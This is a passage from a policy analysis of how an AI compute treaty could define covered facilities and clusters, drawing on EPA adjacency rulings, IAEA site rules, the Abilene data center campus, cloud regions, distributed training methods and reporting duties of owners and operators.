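All three conditions must hold. Apart from the industry code, this test is close to the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a plant site and to the definition in Senator Sanders's moratorium bill. Unlike those texts, it has been through more than 40 years of disputes over what its words mean.

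Most of the trouble has come from the word "adjacent". When the EPA adopted the definition in 1980, it declined to set a distance and promised to decide case by case. Its one clear example was that the pumping stations along a pipeline crossing several states would not be a single source. Over time, its officials began to consider whether two sites depended on each other, as well as how far apart they were. They concluded that a gas processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over some 43 square miles and up to eight miles from the plant, were one source. The owner, Summit Petroleum, challenged this in court, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers to physical nearness and that the working relationship between two sites cannot make them adjacent.

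The EPA has since accepted this view for industry in general, in 2019 guidance that interprets "adjacent" based on proximity alone. It had already decided in 2016 that oil and gas sites within a quarter of a mile of each other count together if they share equipment.

The history is useful for a treaty because an AI cluster invites the same confusion. Two data centers that train one model depend on each other completely, however far apart they are. If "co-located" could mean "working together", the word would duplicate the network test and give inspectors no boundary. A safer treaty would define location by distance, as the court did, and deal with connections in a separate clause. The regulator replaced a vague word with the quarter-mile rule after decades of argument, and a treaty body would probably prefer to start with a number.

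The test can be awkward to apply to data centers. xAI, the AI company that is now part of SpaceX, powers a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Under the Michigan ruling, the two properties are not adjacent merely because the turbines serve the data center; adjacency depends on the distance between them. Their industry codes also differ, since one site generates electricity and the other processes data, although the EPA has traditionally grouped a supporting activity with the main one. In addition, two states issue the permits. The dispute over the turbines has mainly concerned whether xAI could run them without permits by treating them as temporary, so it has not clearly settled whether the two properties are a single source.

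Under a treaty on computing, the turbines would be evidence of what the data center could run, so inspectors might want to see them. A boundary drawn around the chips alone would exclude the turbines. A campus that crossed a national border would complicate matters further, because each state declares only what is on its own territory.

### A line that the state draws

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work with a boundary that the inspected state proposes. The IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which most states with nuclear facilities have adopted in some form, defines a "site" as the area that the state has delimited in its design information for a facility (Article 18).

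The Protocol followed a failure of inspections in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, but only to check declared nuclear material in particular buildings. They had no general right to enter the center's other buildings, and Iraqi scientists were working on a weapons program in some of them.

Under the Protocol, a state must describe every building on a site, including its use, and supply a map. Inspectors may ask for access to any place on the site. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already there for another inspection.

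A state might draw the line as tightly as possible, since every building inside it is open to inspectors. Article 18 limits this by requiring the site to include all installations that are co-located with the facility and provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment plants and certain shielded workshops for radioactive material. The IAEA also has some rights of access beyond the site, though they are more limited, so buildings outside the line are not completely protected from inspection.

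In an AI treaty, the essential services would be the electrical substation, the cooling plant, any generators and the rooms where network cables meet. A state that declared one hall of a campus would have to include the substation that feeds it. But a second hall on the same substation is not a service to the first. If the treaty closely copied the wording of Article 18, the state could argue that the second hall uses the service without belonging to the facility, although the words "provision or use" support the opposite reading. The treaty should therefore require the site to include every building with accelerators that shares a substation, a cooling plant or a network room with the declared hall.

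Letting each state draw the boundaries of its own sites is practical because its officials know the roads, fences and property lines, and a treaty text written in advance cannot anticipate all of them. It also produces the map that inspectors need. But two states may draw very different boundaries around similar campuses, so the number of sites a state declares would be a poor measure of how much computing it has. The approach is better suited to setting inspectors' rights of access than to deciding whether a facility exceeds a threshold.

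### The contiguous campus

Researchers who count AI clusters from the outside need a rule they can apply without the owner's cooperation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) includes systems that can support the training of large models and stand on a "contiguous campus", so two buildings on the same campus can be parts of one system, while data centers in different cities are separate entries. Epoch AI also lists large data centers by campus, and tracks the construction of their buildings with satellite images and permits.

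The rule suits this kind of evidence, because a satellite image shows fences, roads and substations but not the cables inside a hall. It also doesn't depend on ownership, which outsiders often cannot establish. For a treaty, the main uncertainty is the word "contiguous", which leaves unclear whether halls on opposite sides of a public road belong to one campus. US hazardous waste rules address a similar question by treating land on both sides of a road as one site if people can cross straight over at an intersection, but not if they have to travel along the road. Without a provision like this, an operator could divide a campus by giving the county a strip of land for a road, or by selling the strip to someone else.

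Adjacency is a more robust test than contiguity, because properties can be adjacent without touching. A treaty could combine the two by counting all buildings on one tract together, along with any others within a set distance of it. The distance would have to be long enough that nobody would split a campus to escape the treaty, but short enough that unrelated data centers in a crowded district were not counted as one. A quarter of a mile would be too long in places like northern Virginia, where competing companies' data centers stand next to each other. Some condition about control is therefore hard to avoid, though control is difficult to define on shared campuses.

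### Counting the Abilene campus

The campus that Crusoe, a data center developer, has built for Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is a good test of these rules. The counts below use Crusoe's expansion plan of March 2025, which provided for eight buildings with a total of about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts of power. Each building would hold up to 50,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips on a single network. By total processing performance (TPP), that is about 126,000 H100-equivalents per building, or 1 million for the campus.

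| Boundary | Number of facilities | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer envelope | 1, or about 32 | Whether a system larger than the envelope counts once or once per envelope |
| Building (2022 export guidance) | 8 | Nothing further |
| Building, with joined buildings merged (2024 export rule) | 1 or 8 | Whether cables and ducts are a "connection" |
| Structure or group of structures (EU) | 1 or 8 | How the operator or regulator groups the buildings |
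| Adjacent land under common control | 1 | Whether the same company controls all eight buildings |
| State's own drawing | 1 to 8 | The state, subject to the rule on shared services |
| Contiguous campus | 1 | Nothing further, if the land is undivided |

The figure of 32 for the envelope is a rough estimate. A building with 50,000 chips needs about 700 racks. At 200 racks per envelope, that makes four envelopes for each building, the last partly full. The racks stand close together in the data halls, and offices and equipment take up the rest of the building's floor, which is around 500,000 square feet in total. If Crusoe had spread the racks evenly over the whole floor, at one for every 700 square feet, no envelope of ordinary shape would contain enough of them to be a supercomputer.

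Under the common control test, the campus is a single facility only if one company controls all of it. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle rents it, and OpenAI uses the machines, so a treaty would have to specify which company's control counts. If a different customer took over two of the buildings, the campus would become two facilities under a test based on the customer but remain one under a test based on the landlord.

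These differences affect what the treaty covers as well as the length of the list. Under a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each building would be covered on its own, and the choice of boundary would mostly determine how many forms the operator fills in. Under a threshold of 200,000, the campus would have five times the computing power needed for coverage if it counted as one facility, but none of it would be covered if its eight buildings counted separately. The owner of a campus like this therefore has good reason to want each building counted separately, even though a treaty body has good reason to treat the campus as one facility.

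The campus is also a better unit for inspections. The eight buildings share a perimeter and power infrastructure, and inspectors with access to only one could not trace chips in racks moved to another. But a single entry for 1 million H100-equivalents would hide how that capacity is divided among the buildings. Listing each building's capacity under the campus entry, much as a chemical declaration lists the plants on a plant site, would let the treaty body recalculate the total if it later adopted another boundary.

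### How the US government's count changed

The US government has seen how much a definition can affect a count of data centers. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told federal agencies to list their data centers so that they could close some. It set a minimum size of 500 square feet and a standard of reliability, and the agencies reported 2,094 data centers.

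In late 2011 the budget office extended its definition of a data center to facilities of any size. By that December the count of federal data centers had risen to 3,133, according to *Data Center Consolidation* (2012) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The government was trying to reduce the number of data centers, but the count rose because agencies had begun to list server rooms and closets that the earlier definition had excluded.

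The numbers continued to rise as agencies searched more thoroughly. In November 2015 they reported 10,584 data centers, including 3,125 they had already closed, according to a 2016 GAO report. The broad definition does not explain all of the increase, because early inventories were incomplete even by their own standards, but it made a complete count much harder. An agency can find its large data halls from electricity bills and leases, but it has to search its offices to find a closet with two servers. In 2016 the budget office made it explicit that any room with at least one server was a data center.

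In June 2019 the budget office reversed its policy and told agencies to concentrate on larger, purpose-built facilities. Agencies then stopped reporting more than 2,000 smaller ones, without having to shut any of them down. The GAO objected in *Data Center Optimization* (2020) that the government would lose track of these facilities, which the budget office had earlier described as a security risk.

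The federal agencies had little to gain by hiding their rooms, which mostly held ordinary servers, but states under an AI treaty might have much more to gain. If the treaty limited the number of covered facilities, or if governments judged each other's restraint by that number, a state could improve its record by redrawing boundaries. Counting two adjacent campuses as one facility would lower the number without removing any chips, and counting them separately could put both below the threshold. A declaration that gives the number and type of accelerators in each building is harder to manipulate this way, because redrawing boundaries doesn't change the national total of accelerators.

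## Cloud regions and clusters spread over several sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google already sell computing by the "region", a group of data centers in one area, which customers pick from a public list. If a treaty used these regions as its facilities, its officials would have few boundaries to draw, but AI clusters don't follow the regions' boundaries. The companies designed regions to keep customers' websites and databases running through power cuts. One region can hold several clusters that never work together, and the largest clusters now extend across regions.

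### Regions, availability zones and buildings

A region usually consists of several availability zones, which cloud companies design to fail independently. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more separate data centers with their own power and network connections. Each AWS region has at least three zones, up to 100 kilometers apart, and dedicated fiber carries data between them in less than ten milliseconds. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* gives similar distances for its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft aims for a round trip of less than about two milliseconds between zones. However, its *Determine latency between Azure Virtual Machines across availability zones* warns that delays differ too much between regions to generalize.

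The 100-kilometer limit comes from the needs of databases. A bank that keeps its accounts in two zones may want both to record a payment before it confirms the payment to the customer, so the zones must be close enough for this to take only a few milliseconds. They must also be far enough apart that one flood or blackout is unlikely to hit both. Training has no such limit, because a single training step can last several seconds. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so it travels 4,800 kilometers in about 24 milliseconds.

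One suggested rule for drawing campus boundaries groups buildings that share a substation or a cooling plant. That rule also wouldn't group AWS's zones together, because AWS makes sure that they share neither.

Google's zones correspond even less closely to buildings, since a zone can be several buildings or part of one. Google Cloud calls regions and zones "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources". Most of its regions have at least three zones in at least three data centers, some of which it leases from other companies, but in Stockholm, Montreal, Osaka and Mexico, three zones share one or two data centers.

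A zone's name may not identify a single place. In AWS's oldest regions, two customers who opened their accounts before November 2025 may use the same name for different locations. Azure also numbers its zones differently for different customers. AWS has since published *Detailed geographic information for all Amazon Web Services Regions and Availability Zones*, but its examples give locations only by country. A treaty body could use that to work out which state has to declare a zone, but inspectors would still need coordinates.

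### Why a region is not a cluster

Google's cloud region in Council Bluffs, Iowa, holds several generations of TPUs, the company's own accelerators. According to Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones*, customers can rent the newest type in two of the region's zones, the previous type in a third, and two older types in a fourth. The region therefore contains at least four separate pools of accelerators. Adding them together under a treaty would give a correct total, but would not show whether anyone could use all the chips at once.

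One of the Iowa region's four pools is in Lincoln, Nebraska, about 55 miles from Council Bluffs. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists it as one of two zones that have large numbers of accelerators and are separate from the rest of their regions. The other belongs to the Dallas region but is in Austin, about 180 miles away. Google could have sold Austin as its own region, and a treaty that counted by region would then produce a different result for the same chips.

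A cluster can also span more than one region. Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said in 2025 that developers of the largest models "really need" to be able to train across multiple regions, because one data center, or even two, no longer provides enough computing power.

### One training run at several sites

Google has trained models at several sites for years but has disclosed little about how. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, without saying how many or how far apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025) says that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings near each other. This fits SemiAnalysis's description of two areas where Google's largest AI data centers stand close together, one in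 Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. In a May 2025 test over a much longer distance, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Microsoft has built a permanent network for this purpose. In November 2025 it announced, in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, that a new data center in Atlanta would work together with one under construction in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away by Data Center Frontier's estimate. Both belong to a group of sites called Fairwater, and Microsoft plans to connect more of them. It has set aside 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier. One of its managers described "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft was announcing a product and did not report a finished training run. It separated the sites because it could not get enough land and power in one place, a reason that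 is likely to apply to other companies too.

Sevilla and Troynikov worked out what a much larger network would need. Their design has 23 sites next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber, with a total of 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million NVIDIA chips. The model trained on it would have 72 trillion parameters, so each exchange of corrections would come to 144 terabytes. The sites would calculate for about five seconds before each exchange. To finish the exchange in a quarter of a second, neighboring sites would need links of 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

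Such a link would be cheap, and the equipment is already on sale. A Broadcom switch that handles 51,200 Gbit/s costs about $20,000, and each site would need 240 of them. Together with the fiber, the network would cost around $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips. Connecting distant sites would therefore add less than half a percent to the construction bill, which is too little to keep clusters within one region.

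Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power, because a training run spread over several sites has more points of failure and needs permits in many places. They think companies will spread out mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts.

A treaty's network test would count all 23 sites as one cluster if it used the limit suggested for connected halls, 1 Gbit/s per accelerator. The ring's weakest division is into halves, and the two links between them provide about 6.5 Gbit/s for each accelerator on one side. But this result depends on the sites exchanging corrections after every step, as in conventional training, and newer methods avoid that.

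### How less frequent synchronization saves bandwidth

In conventional training, sites working on a model with one trillion 16-bit parameters have to exchange 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits, in each direction after every step. A fully equipped pair of fibers, with 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, could carry that in 0.3 seconds. If the calculation for each step takes five seconds, the chips in two buildings on such a link would be idle about 6 percent of the time. Over a 100 Gbit/s link, the exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle 97 percent of the time.

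DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, is one of the newer methods that let sites train independently between exchanges. A site might make 24 small changes to its own copy of the model and then send only the net change. The net change contains one number for each parameter, just as each small change does, so the site sends a twenty-fourth as much data as it would if it sent every change. Such methods risk reducing the model's quality because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

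A later version also spreads the traffic more evenly over time. Each site divides the model into, say, 24 pieces and sends a different piece after each step, while its chips keep calculating. For the trillion-parameter model, each site sends 667 gigabits every five seconds, or about 133 Gbit/s. If the sites also round each number to 4 bits before sending it, they need only 33 Gbit/s, well below the link speeds in both American texts.

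The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer makes the sites wait for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and sends the result back. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips across the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in one data center. Conventional training on the same connections was more than ten times slower, although the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it. According to DeepMind's summary of the work, Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the connections between the four regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which data centers can often get from existing internet links.

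The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. One with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for its conventional counterpart. The largest model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about models with trillions. The paper finds, however, that the method performs better relative to conventional training as models grow.

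If the method did work at that scale, the 23 sites would need far less fiber. Sending 144 terabytes over 24 steps of five seconds, at 4 bits per number, takes about 2,400 Gbit/s, so three standard 800 Gbit/s channels could replace a link of 6 million Gbit/s. Each accelerator's share across the weakest division of the ring would fall from 6.5 Gbit/s to less than 3 Mbit/s. Under a network test, the sites would then count as 23 separate clusters, even though they would be training the same model.

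Decoupled DiLoCo also makes two other signs that chips belong to separate clusters less reliable. Different generations of chips can now work on the same run, so the separate pools in Google's Iowa region could in principle train a model together. A run also no longer needs a fixed set of sites. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues started with four groups of chips and added up to 12 more when they became available, which shortened the training by 38 percent. Under a definition based on the current job, the cluster would have changed size several times during the run.

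### Four rules for one region

A hypothetical cloud region shows how much depends on a treaty's rule for defining a cluster. The region has four buildings within 60 kilometers of each other, and the treaty requires countries to declare clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more.

| Building | H100s | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70,000 | Training a large model with B |
| B | 50,000 | Training a large model with A |
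| C | 40,000 | Answering users' requests |
| D | 5,000 | Small customers |

Ordinary 400 Gbit/s links join all four buildings, and a fully equipped pair of fibers also joins A and B at 51,200 Gbit/s. A fifth building, E, is in another region 1,000 kilometers away. It has 60,000 H100s and takes part in the same training run as A and B, exchanging updates only occasionally over a 50 Gbit/s link.

| What the state declares | Result | What the rule misses | What the operator must provide |
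|---|---|---|---|
| Each building above the threshold | Nothing | The whole training run | A count of chips per building |
| The region | A, B, C and D: 165,000 | E | A count for the region and a list of its buildings |
| Each building, plus links above 1,000 Gbit/s | A and B: 120,000 | E | A count per building and a map of fast links |
| Any set of sites that runs one job | A, B and E: 180,000 | Chips that could join but are doing something else | Records of jobs at every site |

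The building rule is the easiest to follow and to check. It works well for sites like the Fairwater data centers, which are large enough to exceed almost any threshold by themselves. It fails here because the 180,000 chips training one model are spread across several buildings, none of which holds more than 70,000.

Declaring the region covers most of those chips but also 45,000 that have no part in the run. The company would have to reveal how much capacity it has for its ordinary cloud business, which competitors would like to know. More seriously, the company decides what belongs to a region and can change this for commercial reasons. If it sold building B as part of a new region, neither region would have more than 115,000 chips, and the treaty body could not tell from the declarations that A and B still worked together.

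The rule based on links groups A and B without including C and D. It needs a carefully chosen speed threshold, because cloud companies routinely connect all their zones with fast fiber. At the 300 Gbit/s threshold in the 2024 American proposal, the ordinary 400 Gbit/s links would merge all four buildings, as the region rule does. The rule tests the speed of the link, but officials could also use the bandwidth per accelerator, which is just over 1 Gbit/s for building B. Operators would have to update the map whenever they added a link. They would also want the treaty body to keep it secret, since it would show a saboteur which cables matter most.

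Only the job rule covers E. That rule comes closest to what a treaty on training is meant to address, but a state would have to know what every large customer was running to know what to declare. Part of that information already exists, since cloud companies record chip-hours, network layout and power use for billing, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But each company's records cover only its own computing, so nobody would see the whole job if E belonged to a different provider. The rule would also stop covering A, B and E when the run ended.

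A treaty could use these rules for different purposes. States would list every building above a minimum computing capacity, set well below the main threshold, and give its coordinates, chips and fast links. With a minimum of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the list would include A, B, C and E but not D, which has 5,000 chips. The treaty body could then add up the buildings' capacity itself. A separate duty to report any run that used several listed sites would reveal the connection with E. The low minimum would also make it easier to notice if operators deliberately split their capacity to stay below a threshold.

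The low floor would require operators to give up some privacy and do some paperwork, but most entries would need only a few lines. It would also make the dispute over regions less important, because whether a building was on the list would not depend on the name under which a company sells it.

### Regions that cross a border

AWS extends some of its regions with Local Zones, small outposts that place servers close to customers in other cities. Data Center Dynamics reports that a parent region manages each one. AWS has opened Local Zones in Argentina, Denmark, Finland and Oman, where it had no region, so each depended on a parent region abroad. These zones show that a company can treat computers in two countries as one region, although they are not large AI clusters.

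AI zones could do the same on a larger scale. Google typically puts them within five milliseconds of its standard zones. If that is the round-trip time, a straight fiber between them could be up to 500 kilometers long. Paris, London, Amsterdam and Frankfurt are all within that distance of Brussels.

A treaty that counts by region or by linked buildings can miss a cluster that crosses a border, because each state declares only what is on its own territory. If building A were in one country and building B in another, the first state would have 70,000 H100s and the second 50,000. Each would be below the threshold, although the two buildings together would exceed it if they were in the same country. The treaty would have to count capacity on both sides of the border while each state declared its own buildings. Both states would then report the same link, and the treaty body could compare the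 two reports. If one state had not joined the treaty, the other could declare only its own building and the link, and officials would have to estimate the capacity of the other building.

European governments may have their own reasons to spread clusters over several sites. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* examines how distributed training could combine European clusters that are too small for the most advanced models. Utilities are more willing to supply several small sites than one very large one, and requests for grid connections in different countries can proceed at the same time. Distributed training could let developers use Europe's existing chips for a single run, though it would not add more. Every national cluster might then be below a treaty's threshold while the pool was far above it. The treaty would have to require a joint declaration, which should be easy to arrange because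 governments that set up such a pool openly would have little reason to conceal it.

### The objection that AI is just distributed computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the attempt to separate AI computing from other computing. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. In a related paper, he describes AI as a general function of distributed computing that has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. He concludes that AI governance can't be clearly separated from governance of the whole digital economy, and that many proposals for governing AI would be either unworkable or dangerous because they concentrate so much power.

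Mueller argues that governing AI computing as a general capability would require total control over distributed computing. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and says supporters of hardware controls have to answer it. Training across sites makes the argument more persuasive. If a cluster can include any chips with an internet connection, it has no natural boundary, and any boundary a treaty sets is partly arbitrary. Ansari warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

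A treaty can cover clusters that have no natural boundary, though. The electricity grid is also one connected system, and governments still license power stations individually. A treaty that lists buildings with many accelerators would exclude almost all computing, including most of the devices and networks Mueller describes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) accepts that the new methods could undermine important assumptions behind controlling computing power, but finds that some measures, such as export controls, remain relevant. Export controls apply to individual chips, so they don't depend on where a cluster ends.

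Spreading a run over several sites also doesn't make the sites small. The smallest of the 23 in Sevilla and Troynikov's design would have 300 megawatts and about 110,000 chips, or roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents. Under a threshold of 100,000, every site would have to be declared even if the treaty ignored the network connecting them. Companies that can afford 10 gigawatts of equipment are few and well known.

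The objection is stronger for a training run on thousands of small machines owned by different people. By 2025, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. In one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Epoch AI finds that this kind of training is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at the scale of the largest models. But it considers it unlikely that decentralized developers will gather that much computing power this decade, because someone would have to bring the chips together. That forecast depends on people's incentives, which cheaper chips or a strict treaty could change.

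The strength of Mueller's objection that no one can separate AI from ordinary computing therefore depends on the treaty's threshold. Facilities with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents are few, expensive and hard to confuse with ordinary computing. If the limit were as low as MIRI's 16, a treaty would have to monitor much more ordinary computing.

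## Owners, operators and tenants: whose cluster it is

However a treaty draws the boundary of a facility, several companies may own or use different parts of it. One may own the land, another the building and a third the chips, while a fourth trains its models there from an office in another state. The treaty must specify which of them reports the cluster. If it also counts halls together when they are under common control, it must specify which company's control matters, and that may not be the company that should report.

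### Who holds the Abilene campus

The Abilene campus shows how widely the roles of owner, operator and tenant can be divided among companies. The leases are private, but the companies' announcements and outside records make it fairly clear who does what.

Lancium, an energy company, owns the land and manages the power supply, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center, as Crusoe explained in July 2026. To pay for the eight buildings, Crusoe formed a $15 billion joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). Oracle agreed to rent the site for 15 years, according to a news report that the commentator M.G. Siegler quotes. Oracle also owns the chips, and OpenAI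 uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates their capacity at 1.02 million H100-equivalents as of November 2026.

| Role | Company at Abilene | What it is well placed to report |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | Site boundary, substations, grid connection |
| Building owner | The joint venture | Floor plans, leases |
| Facility operator | Crusoe | Power draw, cooling, access to the halls |
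| Building tenant, chip owner and cloud seller | Oracle | Number and type of chips, network, customers |
| Cloud customer and model developer | OpenAI | Training runs |

Names are a poor guide to who owns, operates or rents a cluster. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Oracle calls the site "Our Abilene campus" and mentions that OpenAI's Astra-6 model was trained there. Oracle owns neither the land nor the buildings. People usually call the site Stargate, but the company of that name had not invested in it, according to the report that Siegler quotes. The law firm's announcement describes the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler". At another Texas site, Haskell County signed its tax agreement with a Delaware company called Haskell DC Owner, LLC, a name that identifies the project but not who is behind it.

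The companies at a site can also change. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus, and Microsoft took over the two extra buildings. Baxtel, a data center directory, reports that Microsoft leased the buildings, while Epoch AI reports that Microsoft acquired the site. In Wyoming, Google bought a site from Crusoe after Crusoe had obtained the approvals and planned the power supply. A treaty body should therefore file its records by location and update the companies' names as they change. The OPCW's declaration forms already give each plant site a code separate from the company's name.

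### Who has to report

Chemical companies report to their own governments under national law, not directly to the OPCW. In the United Kingdom, for example, the energy department collects the reports under a 1996 act, according to its guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A treaty on computing could also let each government choose which company must report. But the Convention's plant site has to be under "one operational control", so governments still need to know what that phrase means.

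The Convention doesn't define the phrase. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which applies the Convention to American industry, tried to explain it in *"Plant" & "Plant Site" Delineation* (2006), a bulletin for chemical companies. According to the bulletin, the operator is probably whoever is responsible for the budget, profits and costs, production planning, and decisions about the plants. Ownership doesn't determine who the operator is. A company should start from the plant and move up its organization chart until it finds the level that has all of these responsibilities. A plant supervisor may be too junior, while the head of a business division may be about right.

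At Abilene, three companies divide these responsibilities. Crusoe runs the buildings, Oracle bought the chips and earns money by renting them out, and OpenAI plans the "production", in the sense that it chooses which models to train. Under a treaty that copied the Convention's phrase, each could plausibly argue that one of the others is the operator.

The 2024 US proposal avoided the problem by listing actions, applying to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. Oracle acquired the chips, so it would clearly have had to report. Crusoe could argue that it developed buildings, which are not clusters until someone installs chips in them. OpenAI can use a million H100-equivalents remotely but never holds the machines. It would possess a cluster only if possession included remote use, which it ordinarily does not. OpenAI would still have had to report its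 largest training runs under the proposal's separate threshold for models.

That is a reasonable division of work, because Oracle can count the chips and OpenAI knows what they are used for. But it works only if the company that owns the chips also manages them. If a bank bought 50,000 accelerators and leased them to an AI developer for their whole working life, the bank would own a cluster it knew little about. A better rule would put the reporting duty on the company that decides who may use the chips. At Abilene that is Oracle, and in the bank's case it is the developer. The rule also works where there is no cloud seller. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). If OpenAI fills the campus with chips for its own use, it will have to report under this rule.

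The other parties could then help officials check the report. The OPCW's form for general chemical factories has one line for "the name of the owner, company, or enterprise operating the plant site". A form for AI clusters would need a line for each role in the table. If Oracle reported 500,000 H100-equivalents while Crusoe reported enough power for twice as many of the same chips, officials could ask about the discrepancy.

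### How chemical officials treat industrial parks

Several companies often share what was once a single chemical works. The former Hoechst works in Frankfurt, for example, is now an industrial park with dozens of firms. The Bureau's bulletin gives American companies a method for drawing the boundaries of plant sites inside such a complex.

The company first identifies the plant it has to declare, then the level of management that controls it. Next it includes every other plant in the same place under that management, even those that make no listed chemicals. It leaves out tenants with their own management, as well as any of its own business units that deal with the declared plant only by contract. Finally, it adds the shared infrastructure that supports any of the included plants, such as a warehouse or power supply, even if another firm runs it. The resulting plant site may cover only part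 of the fenced area.

For the eight Stargate buildings, the method starts with one of Oracle's halls, traces it to Oracle, and then includes all eight buildings. It also adds Lancium's substations because they power the halls. It excludes Microsoft's two buildings, although they have the same developer and landowner.

A test based on distance would have trouble separating Microsoft's buildings from the Stargate buildings. Baxtel's *Lancium* puts one of Microsoft's buildings slightly nearer to the campus's listed position than one of the Stargate buildings is. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that Microsoft's buildings will hold 1.48 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. A rule that ignored control would count both sets of buildings as a single facility of 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which no company could use as a whole.

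Inspectors can still see a neighbor that is left out of the plant site. The Bureau advises companies in large complexes to prepare a tour of the entire complex for inspectors, including shared areas such as utilities and warehouses. At Abilene, such a tour would let inspectors see Microsoft's buildings from the road and ask about any new cable ducts between the two sets of halls, without entering halls that were not under inspection.

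The bulletin also warns companies against drawing their sites too narrowly. A company with four business groups on a complex would find it hard to justify 20 plant sites there, and it might face 20 inspections instead of four. This is a useful deterrent in the chemical industry, where splitting a site usually just leads to more inspections, but splitting an AI cluster could let a company avoid inspections altogether. With a threshold of 200,000 H100-equivalents, the Stargate buildings would all be covered if they were split among four business groups with two buildings each, but none would be covered if they were split among eight groups with one each. An AI treaty should therefore count all the companies under one parent as one company and drop the exception for business units that deal with each other by contract, since a company can write such contracts whenever it likes.

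### Whose control joins clusters together

The bulletin does not extend a plant site to a second plant across town, even if the same company owns both. UK government guidance likewise tells companies to keep each declaration to a single site. An AI treaty could also treat two clusters of one company as separate sites. For example, Vantage, a different developer, is building a second project for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, 20 kilometers from Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects that the site will hold 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Both sites are so large that the treaty would still cover each of them if they were declared separately.

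Counting all the chips a company owns as one cluster would group together chips in distant cities that have no useful connection. Where distant sites can work together, the network tests are a better basis than shared ownership for counting them as one.

In the opposite case, several companies share a building. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100s and a landlord rents space to three tenants with 50,000 each. If the tenants are unrelated, none controls a covered cluster, and none could report on behalf of the others. If all three are shell companies for one developer, that developer has 150,000 chips in a single building, but the landlord's records might look the same as if the tenants were unrelated.

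As with connected halls, a treaty could have officials presume that all the chips in a building are one cluster until the tenants show that they have different parent companies, different customers and no fast network between them. The landlord would report the building's total capacity and its tenants' names. Honest tenants could rebut the presumption with a few documents. Shell companies would have to lie to the government in writing, and prosecutors could use those false statements against them even if inspectors found nothing.

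Control must also mean control over the computing. Crusoe can cut the power to the buildings it operates, but it can't decide to train a model on the chips inside them. If the treaty relied on a shared developer or landlord, it would count rival companies' clusters as one. The treaty should count two halls in one place together if the same company allocates their chips or the same customer uses them.

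Partial ownership makes it harder to decide whose cluster it is. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* that Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent of OpenAI. If the treaty treated two companies as one when either held 25 percent of the other, Microsoft's buildings in Abilene and the Stargate buildings would form a single cluster. A majority test would make them separate clusters. O'Brien reports that the companies increasingly develop AI separately, which favors the majority test here. But a shareholder with less than half of a company can sometimes direct it through contracts or board seats, so the treaty should also cover anyone with that power.

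### Joint ventures and short rentals

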